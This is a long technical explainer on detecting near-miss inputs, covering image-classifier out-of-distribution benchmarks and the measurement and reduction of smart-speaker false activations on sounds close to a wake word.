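Mahalanobis++ scores about 0.10 higher than the MSP on distant inputs but slightly lower on near ones. ViM and KNN also score higher than the MSP on distant inputs but clearly lower on near ones. A developer who chose a detector for its results on distant inputs could therefore get one that is worse at detecting near misses. With a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ scored 0.799 on near inputs, still well below its 0.933 on distant ones.

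Shin and Kim attribute the gap to which features an input activates. Each class has features that are typically strong for its members. A distant input fails to activate most of the features of its predicted class, which lowers its logits and places it far from the training data. A near miss activates them much as a genuine member would. A fox has the fur, snout and ears that a classifier associates with "dog", so a score based on the overall strength of those features differs little between a fox and a dog.

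The proportions between the features may still be unusual. PLUS looks for this by first training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each feature vector down into many patterns of which only a few are active at once. For each class c, it keeps the 16 patterns that are most active on average. It then projects the input onto those 16 directions to get a short vector u, and measures

z = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c),

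where μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the training pictures of class c along the same directions. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class, whereas the standard score uses one covariance for all. PLUS puts z and the original score on a common scale and adds half of z to the score.

The addition raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. The benefit over Mahalanobis++ disappeared with 16 random directions, so the gain comes from how each class varies along its own typical features. The classifier had already computed this information, but the earlier scores did not use it. The gain is modest, and for Mahalanobis++ on the vision transformer, near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.811 while far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923. Reweighting also cannot recover a relevant feature that the classifier never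 learned, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

### Building a test from neighbouring classes

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which selects unfamiliar classes by how close they are in meaning to the familiar ones. Its "easy" and "hard" sets each contain 1,000 ImageNet-21k classes that are absent from the 1,000-class ImageNet, with the closer classes in the hard set.

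Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar classes were usually better at rejecting new ones. On the hard set, the correlation was 0.88 across network types and almost perfect within the ResNet family. This fits the idea that rejecting near misses requires new information, because features that separate similar known classes may also separate a known class from similar unknown ones. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included the supposedly unseen classes.

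SSB relies on class names, but a picture can contain objects that its class name doesn't cover. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each of several test sets. Excluding unclear cases, they found an object from a familiar class in 41.6% of the SSB-hard pictures, 53.4% of the SSB-easy pictures and 57.0% of the pictures in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs.

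Better models score worse on such pictures. One test photograph showed a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses contained a familiar object.

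The faults also hid most of the difference between SSB's hard and easy levels. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that, with the large classifier EVA02-L, the best of 21 detectors for each set accepted 33.1% of the hard pictures and 30.0% of the easy ones as familiar. On small samples without the faulty pictures, the shares were 24.0% and 7.3%, so closeness in meaning makes detection harder. OpenOOD's near group includes SSB-hard in its original form, so the near-OOD figures in the table above probably understate what the detectors can do.

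### Checking every picture

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes they expected to be challenging and inspected every picture themselves, discarding any in which a familiar object was even partly visible, which left 5,879 pictures. Many of the detectors they tested did not consistently beat the MSP on NINCO.

Some classes were hard to label as familiar or unfamiliar. One ImageNet class has the names "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The scientific name covers only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan is still an orangutan, so Bitterwolf and colleagues did not count it as unfamiliar. They treated the northern elephant seal as outside the class "sea lion", partly because elephant seals lack external ears. A viewer who doesn't know this could easily mistake an elephant seal for a sea lion.

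Yang and colleagues' test set, ImageNet-OOD, instead controls for differences in the raw signal. Its 31,807 pictures come from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different camera or website. The team removed all classes of living things because WordNet categorises them inconsistently, and spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people could tell apart from ImageNet's. They left out the viola, for example, because it is hard to distinguish from a violin unless the two are side by side.

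Newer scores lost almost all of their advantage on this test. Averaged over 13 networks, ViM's AUROC was 0.889 on the web photographs of OpenImage-O, compared with 0.846 for the MSP. On ImageNet-OOD both scored 0.798, and no other detector beat the MSP by as much as 0.01. Some of the progress on earlier tests may therefore have come from detecting differences in where the pictures came from.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether detectors score a photograph of a new class as more unfamiliar than a sketch of a known one. In random pairs, MSP gave the photograph the more unfamiliar score 46% of the time, ViM 32% and KNN 26%. A monitor meant to catch new kinds of object would therefore flag sketches of familiar objects more often than photographs of new ones.

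### Mislabelled pictures from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues found near misses that had already fooled people. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. They assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 pictures, most of which they marked "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these 2,597 pictures to two trained annotators, along with a language model's description of each picture, the results of a reverse image search, and the familiar classes most easily confused with it. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements.

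Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures confirmed to show something outside ImageNet's classes. The pictures cover 522 concepts, and slightly more than half show a close sibling of the originally labelled class. Examples are a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive".

The next table compares the four test sets using EVA02-L. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that the best of 21 detectors accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

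| Test set | What makes the pictures close | Pictures | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Challenging classes, each picture checked by hand | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Same collection process as ImageNet | 31,807 | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close in meaning | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Earlier annotators confused them with a familiar class | 655 | 65.0% |

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't explain the gap, since the sampling error is less than four percentage points either way. But the figure doesn't estimate how often a deployed monitor would fail to flag a near miss, because these pictures were selected from those that had misled people. The classifiers may also have learned some of the errors, since ImageNet's training pictures went through a similar process and probably include some tayras labeled "weasel". If a classifier trained on those pictures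 accepted another tayra, it would be correct according to its training data.

### Why the best result is 64.4% in one test and 51% in another

According to the abstract of the Fi-ImageNet-1k paper, no combination of model and detector has an FPR@95 (the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted) below 51%. The best result for a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels is 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, combined with a version of the relative Mahalanobis score. The best result for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%, so a far larger model brought only a limited improvement.

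The 51% comes from a different kind of system, an image-text model called SigLIP2-g, used with a method called NegLabel. NegLabel compares each picture with the names of familiar classes and with negative labels for other things. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of negative labels while keeping the model and scoring formula the same.

| Negative labels | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
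|---|---|---|
| None (best other score) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Words from WordNet far from the class names | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Siblings of each class, written by a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The true names of the objects | 6.0% | 13.8% |

For the third row, GPT-5.4 listed 20 things that people might confuse with each class. Adding the WordNet words to this list lowered SigLIP2-g's figure very slightly, to 51.2%, the lowest for any method a developer could use. The true names serve only as a reference, because nobody would have them in advance.

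These results show that new information, rather than a new threshold, reduces the errors. SigLIP2-g's features were already good enough to recognise 94% of the pictures as unfamiliar once the detector had the right words to compare them with. The WordNet labels helped little because NegLabel leaves out the words closest to the class names.

Lengthening the list of siblings beyond about 20 to 40 per class stopped helping on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the longest list made the results slightly worse. This is likely because the extra names also match familiar pictures, which forces the threshold to move. Siblings also did worse than the WordNet words on NINCO, where they let through 50.4% of the pictures on average, compared with 44.9% for the WordNet words and 40.7% for both lists together.

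### When people can't find the boundary

Only a quarter of the 2,597 disputed pictures ended up in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The annotators found that 962 of the others showed an object from a familiar class, and they could not settle the remaining 980. Even among the 474 pictures the earlier team had marked as containing no ImageNet object, 197 turned out to contain one.

The boundary of a class is therefore partly unclear even to careful people with good tools. Some pictures don't contain enough information to determine the right label. Volkov and colleagues describe a snake that ImageNet had labelled a Saharan horned viper. Horned vipers and sidewinders have evolved to look so alike that non-experts can hardly tell them apart. The team identified the snake as a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Both species are ImageNet classes, so this was an error between known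 classes, but the same difficulty arises when a dataset includes only one of two lookalikes.

Leaving out ambiguous images makes a benchmark fairer, but a deployed monitor still has to handle them. If two experts would disagree about whether an input belongs to a known class, it is somewhat arbitrary to count its rejection as a false alarm or its acceptance as a missed anomaly. Developers can instead decide which error would do more harm and write the class definition accordingly.

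### A familiar class labelled "unfamiliar"

Balachandran found a leak between training and test data that made a detector look worse than guessing, although such leaks usually make a method look too good. The model sorted scanned documents into types, and the test used memos as the unfamiliar class because they resemble the other documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it usually ranked a memo as more familiar than a document from the familiar classes.

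The detector was right, because the model had learned memos as one of its classes and memos were still in the data used to fit the detector. When Balachandran deleted them and retrained the model, the AUROC for the same detector and document type rose to 0.911. Correcting the leak changed other scores too, raising the ordinary Mahalanobis score from 0.555 to 0.937. This mistake is easy to make when designing a difficult test, because the closest available class is often one the model was trained on.

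Balachandran based a check on the symptoms that requires no retraining. If the model has learned a class, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples can separate that class almost perfectly, but a detector fitted to data that include the class cannot. The check flags a test if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and that of the better of two ordinary detectors is below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests.

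The check flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. That pair has no leak, but the two datasets are very hard to tell apart. The common pairings therefore seem free of leaks, although Balachandran did not audit the larger ImageNet tests.

### A detector that recognises the test set

Lee and Kang audited the opposite error, a reported improvement that was mostly not real. The linear detector they fitted to unfamiliar pictures did much worse on collections it had not seen. On ImageNet it kept only about a quarter of its apparent advantage over VarRatio, their untuned score, and on CIFAR-100 it kept none.

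Suppose a test collection consists mainly of wild fungi, which a classifier places close to its class "mushroom". A detector fitted on half of the collection can learn to flag anything close to "mushroom". It will do well on the other half but will be useless for detecting foxes.

Lee and Kang's comparison of detectors with and without class names supports this explanation. On ImageNet, the inflation (the drop in AUROC on a new collection) was 0.083 for a detector that received the distance to each named class and 0.031 for one that received the same distances sorted by size. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.168 and 0.068.

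The number of fitted parameters mattered much less. Increasing it from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 inputs, raised the inflation by only 0.016, so the inflation is not ordinary overfitting. Developers who fit a detector to examples of near misses need to hold back at least one entire collection for the final test.

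## Measuring false activations on sounds close to a wake word

Wake-word researchers can estimate both how often near misses occur and what share of them a detector accepts, because they can play hours of ordinary speech to a voice assistant and count how often it wakes. Image benchmarks such as NINCO measure only the share accepted. They can't measure how often near misses occur, because nobody knows how often users will, for example, give a cat-and-dog classifier a photo of a fox.

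### From sound to a decision

A wake-word detector cuts the incoming sound into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. The detector in *LLM-Synth4KWS*, for example, uses 25-millisecond slices and 40 pitch bands. A small neural network computes the wake-word score from the most recent measurements. If users can choose their own wake word, the detector instead compares the sound with a few recordings of the chosen phrase.

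Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. Its detector scored sounds between 0 and 1. When a score passed 0.57, the speaker's light came on and the Echo began sending audio to Amazon. The threshold fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. Amazon's software labelled any score between 0.1 and 0.57 a "NearMiss", and the Echo uploaded nothing in those cases. The label depends only on the score, so a phrase that merely resembles "Alexa" but scores 0.6 wakes the device and isn't labelled a "NearMiss".

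A more powerful model on Amazon's servers then checked the audio for the wake word. If it found none, it signaled the Echo to stop, usually within a second or two of the light coming on. By then the Echo had uploaded at least one or two seconds of speech. If the server model also mistook the sound for the wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

Apple, Google and Microsoft also used a server check, so "false activation" can mean either that the light came on or that the server accepted the sound too. Schönherr and colleagues counted 197 times when the light of Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, came on by mistake, and the server accepted only eight of those sounds.

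### Hours of ordinary audio and lists of similar phrases

One kind of test plays long recordings that don't contain the wake word and counts false accepts per hour. Another plays a list of phrases that sound like the wake word and reports what share of them the detector accepts. If phrase i comes up r_i times an hour and the detector accepts it with probability a_i, the expected number of false activations per hour from those phrases is

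Σ_i r_i a_i.

Testing a device on a list of phrases can measure how often it accepts each phrase (a_i), but not how often each phrase comes up in a home (r_i). If a device accepts 10% of near misses, a home where such phrases come up 0.5 times an hour gets an average of one false activation every 20 hours, while a home where they come up five times an hour gets one every two hours.

A long recording measures the total rate of false activations directly, but only for the speech it contains. A device that wakes by mistake 0.05 times an hour during a test might accept 10% of near misses in audio that has few of them, or 1% in audio that has ten times as many. The developer needs the list of near misses to tell these cases apart and to predict how often the device will wake by mistake in a home with different conversations.

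The average over a list can also mislead if the detector accepts some phrases far more often than others. If it always accepts one phrase out of ten and never the other nine, its average is 10%, but a household that uses that phrase five times an hour will wake the device five times an hour. Schönherr and colleagues found such a phrase in German, where "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") is easily confused with "Amazon" and is common in weather forecasts.

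### Smart speakers in front of a television

The two large field studies tested devices in 2019 and 2020, so their rates apply to the hardware and software of that time. Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each. They played each of 13 English audio samples twice. The samples were about 24 hours long; five came from television shows, four from news programmes and four from speech datasets, including one of dinner parties.

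Whenever a speaker lit up, the researchers replayed the surrounding ten seconds of audio ten times to confirm the trigger. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". The table gives the counts for the English wake words, with hourly rates calculated from the length of the audio. Each sample was played twice, so playing it once would probably cause somewhat fewer activations.

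| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours of audio | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 0.63 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 0.32 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 0.26 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 0.21 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 0.14 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 0.07 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 0.03 |

Many of the triggers were near misses that sounded like the wake word. "A lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke the device listening for "Computer", and "a city" woke Siri. Others were names that the training data may have lacked, such as "Eddard" for "Echo" and "Montana" for "Cortana". Some are harder to explain, including "Utah" for "Computer" and a car horn for "Alexa".

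None of the devices activated during six hours of environmental noise. This is weak evidence that speech is the main problem, because six hours without an activation shows only that a device's false activation rate on noise is probably below about one every two hours, and most of the devices activated less often than that on speech.

These counts leave out some activations that an owner would also consider mistakes. The word "Amazon" occurred 67 times in the audio, mostly in news about the company or fires in the rainforest. A detector that activates when a newsreader says "Amazon" has recognised the word correctly, even though nobody was speaking to the device.

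In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used only television audio. They played 134 hours of 12 shows, containing just over a million words, twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom. They used a camera to detect when the speakers' lights came on, and also checked network traffic and the recordings that Amazon and Google listed in users' accounts. For the Amazon and Google devices, the camera footage and account records matched for at least 96% of false activations.

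Dubois and colleagues' best-known figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is a worst case from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during one show, *Riverdale*. Over all the shows, that device had 53 distinct false activations in the American tests, or about 0.40 per hour of audio. Most false activations lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted ten seconds or more. The published paper replaced preliminary findings that they withdrew after improving their analysis.

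Both teams tested Apple's HomePod and the Invoke, a speaker with Cortana, and their results on television shows disagree.

| Speaker | Schönherr and colleagues, 120 hours | Dubois and colleagues, 134 hours |
|---|---|---|
| HomePod | 2 | 51 |
| Invoke | 94 | 54 |

In one team's results, the HomePod had almost no false activations, while in the other's it did about as badly as the Invoke. The counting rules probably explain part of the difference. Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers they could confirm by replaying the audio, while Dubois and colleagues counted any activation recorded by the camera in either of two playings. Most of these activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of all playings, including ten later replays. The teams also treated related words differently. Dubois and colleagues counted activations caused by "Alexandria" as false, but Schönherr and colleagues would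 have discarded them. Neither rule explains why the Invoke did better in the study with the looser count, so the choice of shows and the software versions may matter too.

A trigger that works only some of the time probably has a score close to the threshold. The loudspeaker and microphone add a little noise, and the detector's windows start at a slightly different point each time the recording is played. This can be enough to move the score across the threshold, so playing a recording only once will miss some of the phrases that can wake the device.

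Neither study measured how reliably the devices woke when their owners spoke to them from across a room, so a low count of false activations might only mean that the manufacturer chose a strict threshold. Dubois and colleagues found a hint of this, since the word "computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles but woke a device listening for it only 12 times. They suggest that the devices try to ignore wake words spoken out of context, but simply failing to recognise the word would produce the same result.

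### Searching for phrases that wake a device

Television dialogue contains only the near misses that scriptwriters happen to use. Schönherr and colleagues therefore also played 50,000 English words to the devices, each in ten synthetic voices, and recorded 826 triggers. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports a similar test, in which 89 words reliably woke an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Alexa".

In *FakeWake* (2021), Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm rather than a dictionary to generate near misses, which they call fuzzy words. A synthetic voice spoke a set of candidates, and the algorithm kept those that were best at waking the device, then combined and altered them to produce the next set. The search found 965 fuzzy words for eight popular smart speakers.

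Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree, a model that sorts examples through a series of simple questions, to find which sounds determined whether a phrase woke the device. A few sounds were decisive, and for "Alexa" the most important was the "ks" in the middle. A detector may rely on such a sound because few other words in its training data contain it. A phrase with a "ks" could then wake the device even if the rest sounds unlike "Alexa".

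To reduce these false activations, Chen and colleagues retrained the detector with fuzzy words as examples of what to reject. For "Alexa", this cut the share of fuzzy words that the detector accepted from 22.89% to 0.25%. They could test this only on an open-source detector, since outsiders can't retrain the models inside commercial speakers. They also used only one synthetic voice at a distance of 20 centimetres, so the result doesn't show how the retrained detector would respond to the same words in other voices or from across a room.

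*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated this kind of search on newer devices. The most effective fuzzy words woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. These rates are for the best word found for each device, so strong near misses still existed in 2023, but the results don't measure how common they were. The successful words sounded so much like the real ones that a person might have mistaken them too, so it is debatable whether accepting them is a fault in the detector, as with the pictures that confused ImageNet's annotators.

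### How similar two phrases sound

The usual measure of similarity is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The sequences can be letters or phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. "Friend" and "trend" are two edits apart in letters, because the "f" changes and the "i" disappears, but only one apart in phonemes. Phonemes make more sense for a detector that receives only sound.

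A plain count treats every edit as equally important. Schönherr and colleagues instead gave each kind of edit its own weight:

distance = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted phonemes, and N is the total number of phonemes. They chose the weights that best predicted which words had woken the devices, which gave s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24. Extra sounds are therefore cheap, while missing or wrong sounds are expensive.

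"Alexa" has six phonemes. "A lesson" lacks the "k" (1.30) and adds an "n" (0.24), so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24)/6, or 0.26. A phrase that contained all of "Alexa" plus two extra sounds would also be two edits away, but its distance would be only 0.08. The lower distance fits how a detector works, because the evidence for the wake word is still present when other sounds surround it.

The full version of the measure also gives each phoneme its own weight, so that swapping two similar vowels adds less to the distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant. Schönherr and colleagues tested it on wake words they had not used to choose the weights. For each wake word, they took the 100 closest of the 50,000 words and counted how many had woken the device.

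| Wake word | Plain count of edits | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" | 9 | 24 |
| "Computer" | 17 | 32 |
| "Echo" | 4 | 12 |
| "Amazon" | 1 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 3 | 5 |
| "Cortana" | 13 | 10 |
| "Hey Cortana" | 9 | 6 |

The weights improved the results for five of these wake words and worsened them for the two Cortana phrases. Even for "Computer", two-thirds of the closest words did not wake the device in any of the ten voices. The results also make the measure look slightly better than it is, because the researchers first removed the triggers that no choice of weights could explain, which left only 255 of the 826.

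Other results confirm that a short edit distance is a poor guide to what will wake a device. *LeakyPick* converted its 89 words to a phonetic code and counted the edits between each code and the one for "Alexa". The distance was at least three for 52 of them, which is large because the code for "Alexa" has only four letters. In *FakeWake*, edit distance did not separate the words that woke a device from those that didn't, because it ignores which sounds the detector relies on.

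Measures of the distance between two pieces of text also can't account for the voice. Dubois and colleagues found that "I care about" and "I messed up" had repeatedly woken Alexa, but when they read the subtitles of such scenes aloud themselves, they often couldn't reproduce the activation. The actor's tone and accent, the background music and the room must all have contributed.

A learned distance can use the sound itself. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) represents words as vectors, with words that sound alike close together, and uses the distances to predict how easily listeners or machines would confuse them. To compare possible wake words, it adds up each one's expected confusion with every word in the vocabulary, using a language model to account for how likely each word is. This is much like the sum of r_i a_i above, and a company could calculate it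 before choosing a name for its assistant. The sum is only a prediction, and the paper cautions that a detector's real performance also depends heavily on its design and training. Two versions of the model also gave different rankings for two of the five wake words in the example.

A longer wake phrase usually reduces false activations. Of the 50,000 words, 45 woke the Invoke by resembling "Cortana" and 38 by resembling "Hey Cortana". But "Echo", the shortest wake word, had only 23 such triggers, so a short word can also cause few false activations if few common words sound like it. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word phrases because adding "Hey" takes almost no extra effort from the user.

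### Hard pairs and vowel groups

Researchers who develop detectors for user-chosen phrases need near misses for thousands of phrases. *Learning Audio-Text Agreement for Open-vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (2022) introduced LibriPhrase, a test built from audiobook recordings. Each item pairs a written phrase with a recording, and the detector has to decide whether they match. The pairs that don't match are "easy" or "hard" according to their Levenshtein distance. Hard pairs include "friend" with "trend" and "the river" with "the giver".

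The paper's detector had an AUROC of 96.7% on the easy pairs but 73.6% on the hard ones. Later detectors have reached about 95% on the hard pairs, but a developer who tested only easy pairs would have seen little room for improvement.

*LLM-Synth4KWS* reports a similar gap for an ordinary detector on LibriPhrase recordings of about one second. The area under the DET curve (lower is better) was 0.012% for easy pairs such as "apartment" and "water", and 14.4% for hard pairs such as "apartment" and "abatement".

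The same paper proposes a measure called c-AUC, for words that share a vowel. User tests had suggested that detectors have particular trouble with such words. The measure uses Speech Commands, a collection of recordings of 35 short words, and works as follows:

1. Sort the words into groups by vowel, merging very similar vowels and dropping any group with fewer than three words.
2. Treat each word in turn as the wake word, and test the detector only on recordings from that word's group. "Right", for example, competes only with "nine" and "five".
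3. Calculate the area under the error curve for each word, average within each group, and then average over the nine groups.

The ordinary detector's area was 0.490% when each word was tested against all the others and 0.915% by the c-AUC measure. Results varied widely between groups, and the worst, at 2.22%, was the group that contains both "three" and "tree".

Sharing a vowel is a loose standard for a near miss, since few people would confuse "right" with "five". This is probably why the detector did so much better on the vowel groups than on LibriPhrase's hard pairs. Both measures also average over every threshold, including many that would wake a device constantly, and both use short clips instead of continuous sound. They are useful for comparing how well detectors separate similar words, but not for estimating how often a detector would wake by mistake in everyday use.

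### Synthetic voices, accents and private data

Synthetic speech lets researchers test thousands of phrases without hiring speakers, and anyone with the same software can repeat the test. But a synthetic voice may pronounce words in ways that people don't. *LLM-Synth4KWS* reports that one speech generator probably made "three" and "tree" sound almost identical, in which case no detector could separate them. A detector trained partly on synthetic speech also did slightly worse on human recordings when its threshold allowed less than 1% false accepts. *LLM-Synth4KWS* tentatively suggests that the detector had adapted to synthetic voices and was less confident about real ones. This is a serious weakness because a working wake-word detector has to operate at such strict thresholds.

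Accents and other languages can cause false activations that a test in one standard accent would miss. In Dubois and colleagues' study, *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word of any show, many of them during Spanish dialogue. Unclear or heavily accented speech also caused false activations in other shows. Schönherr and colleagues played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and German, with each device set to the matching language. The wake word "Computer" had nine false activations in English and one in German. They found no notable difference between male and female readers.

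Recordings from real use avoid both problems, but companies rarely share them. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, which people had labelled as intentional or unintentional. The researchers work for Samsung, and the data is private. In 1,309 of the interactions (36%), the user had not meant to wake the assistant. That share is weak evidence about ordinary use unless one knows how Samsung selected the interactions, and calculating an hourly rate would require knowing how many hours the assistant was listening.

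The Samsung data shows how hard it is to undo a false activation afterwards. Saraswat and colleagues gave a language model the transcript, details of the sound and other context, and asked it whether the user had meant to speak to the assistant. At a confidence threshold of 0.90, the model let through 75% of the unintentional activations. It also blocked 3% of intentional requests with clean audio and 11% of those with noise or other problems.

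A company that publishes a false-activation rate has to choose the audio, the threshold, whether to count activations that the server later cancels, and whether responding to "Alexandria" is an error. In Schönherr and colleagues' study, Cortana's rate would be about 0.63 an hour if every time the light came on counted, but 0.03 if only activations the server confirmed did. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity of its speakers since April 2020, so the rate for a single product now also depends on the user's setting. Two companies' figures are comparable only if they used the same audio and counting rules, and also report how many real wake words their devices missed.

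None of the later measurements described here repeats the long playback tests on current devices. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022) is the journal version of Schönherr and colleagues' study. The products have since changed, and Google has begun replacing its older assistant with Gemini on phones.

### The Google and Apple settlements

False activations have led to two large class-action settlements in the United States. Users sued Google in 2019, alleging that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without their consent, including after "False Accepts". They also alleged that Google had passed some recordings to outside contractors. According to Reuters' *Google settles Google Assistant privacy lawsuit for $68 million* (2026), they also accused the company of using the conversations for targeted advertising.

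National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* reports that a federal court in California approved Google's $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026. Buyers of Google's own devices can expect an estimated $18 to $56 each. Other users and members of their households can expect $2 to $10 if a false accept led to a recording of them or if Google disclosed their recordings to a contractor.

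Apple agreed at the start of 2025 to pay $95 million over similar allegations about Siri. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to Thubron's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*. The Apple settlement received final approval in September 2025, according to The News International's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement over voice assistant spying lawsuit*.

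Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations, including the one about advertising, were true. The field studies do support the narrower claim that these assistants sometimes woke and uploaded speech when nobody had said the wake word. Even the lowest rate in Schönherr and colleagues' table, 0.03 false activations an hour, would produce 120,000 false activations a day across a million devices each exposed to four hours of speech daily.

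## Reducing false activations on sounds close to a wake word

The simplest way to reduce false activations is to raise the detector's threshold, but the device then misses more real wake words. Developers would rather make the detector better at telling the wake word from similar sounds. They can train it on near misses, or add later checks that use more computing power or a different kind of evidence.

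### Hard-example mining

Training on most recordings without the wake word improves a detector very little, because it already gives them low scores. Hard-example mining, an older method, looks for the moments that are difficult for the detector. In Hou and colleagues' version, the detector scores every hundredth of a second of a recording that doesn't contain the wake word. The training program picks the highest-scoring moment, blocks out two seconds on either side, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then trains the detector on the highest-scoring of these moments, using at most ten for each example of the wake word. The selection changes during training, as sounds that were difficult at first become easy.

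At one false accept per hour, a detector trained this way missed 46% fewer wake words than the strongest baseline with one type of network and 23% fewer with another. When Hou and colleagues picked the moments at random instead, the detector did worse than that baseline, so the benefit came from choosing difficult examples, not just from using fewer examples. However, mining can only find near misses that someone has already recorded.

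### Misspelling "Hey Google"

Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *GraphemeAug*, generated near misses for "Hey Google" by changing its spelling:

1. A program inserts a letter, deletes one, or replaces a vowel with another vowel or a consonant with another consonant. One edit can produce "Hey Poogle" or "He Google", and three can produce "Hevy Gologlu".
2. The program takes the transcript of a real recording, such as "Hey Indy, what's the weather?", and replaces "Hey Indy" with the misspelled phrase.
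3. A speech generator reads the new transcript aloud, copying the voice and rhythm of the original speaker.
4. The researchers add simulated echo and background noise, making 25 versions of each recording.
5. They label these recordings as not containing the wake word and use them for 10% of the negative examples in training.

All the other training examples were synthetic too. The team tested the detector on 61,736 recordings of people saying "Hey Google" and three sets of recordings that it should reject. The first had 20,190 recordings of ordinary speech. The second had 9,595 synthetic phrases, each three edits from the wake word, based on speakers held back from training. The third had 3,779 recordings of people saying English phrases that sound like the wake word. The team chose these phrases by hand as things users might plausibly say. The table gives the AUROC for each set.

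| Near misses used in training | Ordinary speech | Synthetic near misses | Recorded near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Misspellings with one edit | 99.61% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Misspellings with three edits | 99.63% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Phrases from the recorded test set | 99.57% | 91.7% | 99.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise from 96.9% to 98.8% on synthetic near misses as a 61% improvement because the gap to a perfect score shrank by that much, from 3.1 points to 1.2. On recorded near misses, training with single edits closed 54% of the gap.

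The result on recorded phrases is more useful, because people are unlikely to say something like "Hevy Gologlu" near a phone. The detector trained on 433 single-edit misspellings did as well on the recorded phrases as the detector in the last row of the table, even though that detector had trained on synthetic versions of those same phrases. The detector in the last row also did worse on synthetic near misses than one trained on no near misses.

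On ordinary speech, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues treat this as no change, which is reasonable because each figure is an average over ten versions of the detector that varied considerably. Even a small loss could matter, though, because ordinary speech makes up most of the audio a device receives. A count of false accepts per hour would have shown whether it does, but they report only AUROC and error curves.

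The variety of misspellings mattered more than the number of edits. Increasing the number of different misspellings from 10 to 10,000 closed 58% of the gap on synthetic near misses. Very small edits are risky because they can leave the pronunciation unchanged. For example, replacing one vowel in "Hey Google" gives "Hay Google", which sounds the same, so a detector trained to reject it also learns to reject the wake word.

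### Training for phrases that users choose

If users can choose their own wake word, developers don't know in advance which phrases to misspell, so the detector has to learn to tell similar words apart in general. For *LLM-Synth4KWS*, Google researchers asked a language model for 100 simple words containing each of 20 English vowels, then generated 100 synthetic recordings of each word. In half the training steps, the detector had to tell apart eight words with the same vowel, such as "keep", "sleep" and "creep". In the other half, it trained on eight random words, which rarely sound alike, from a collection of real recordings.

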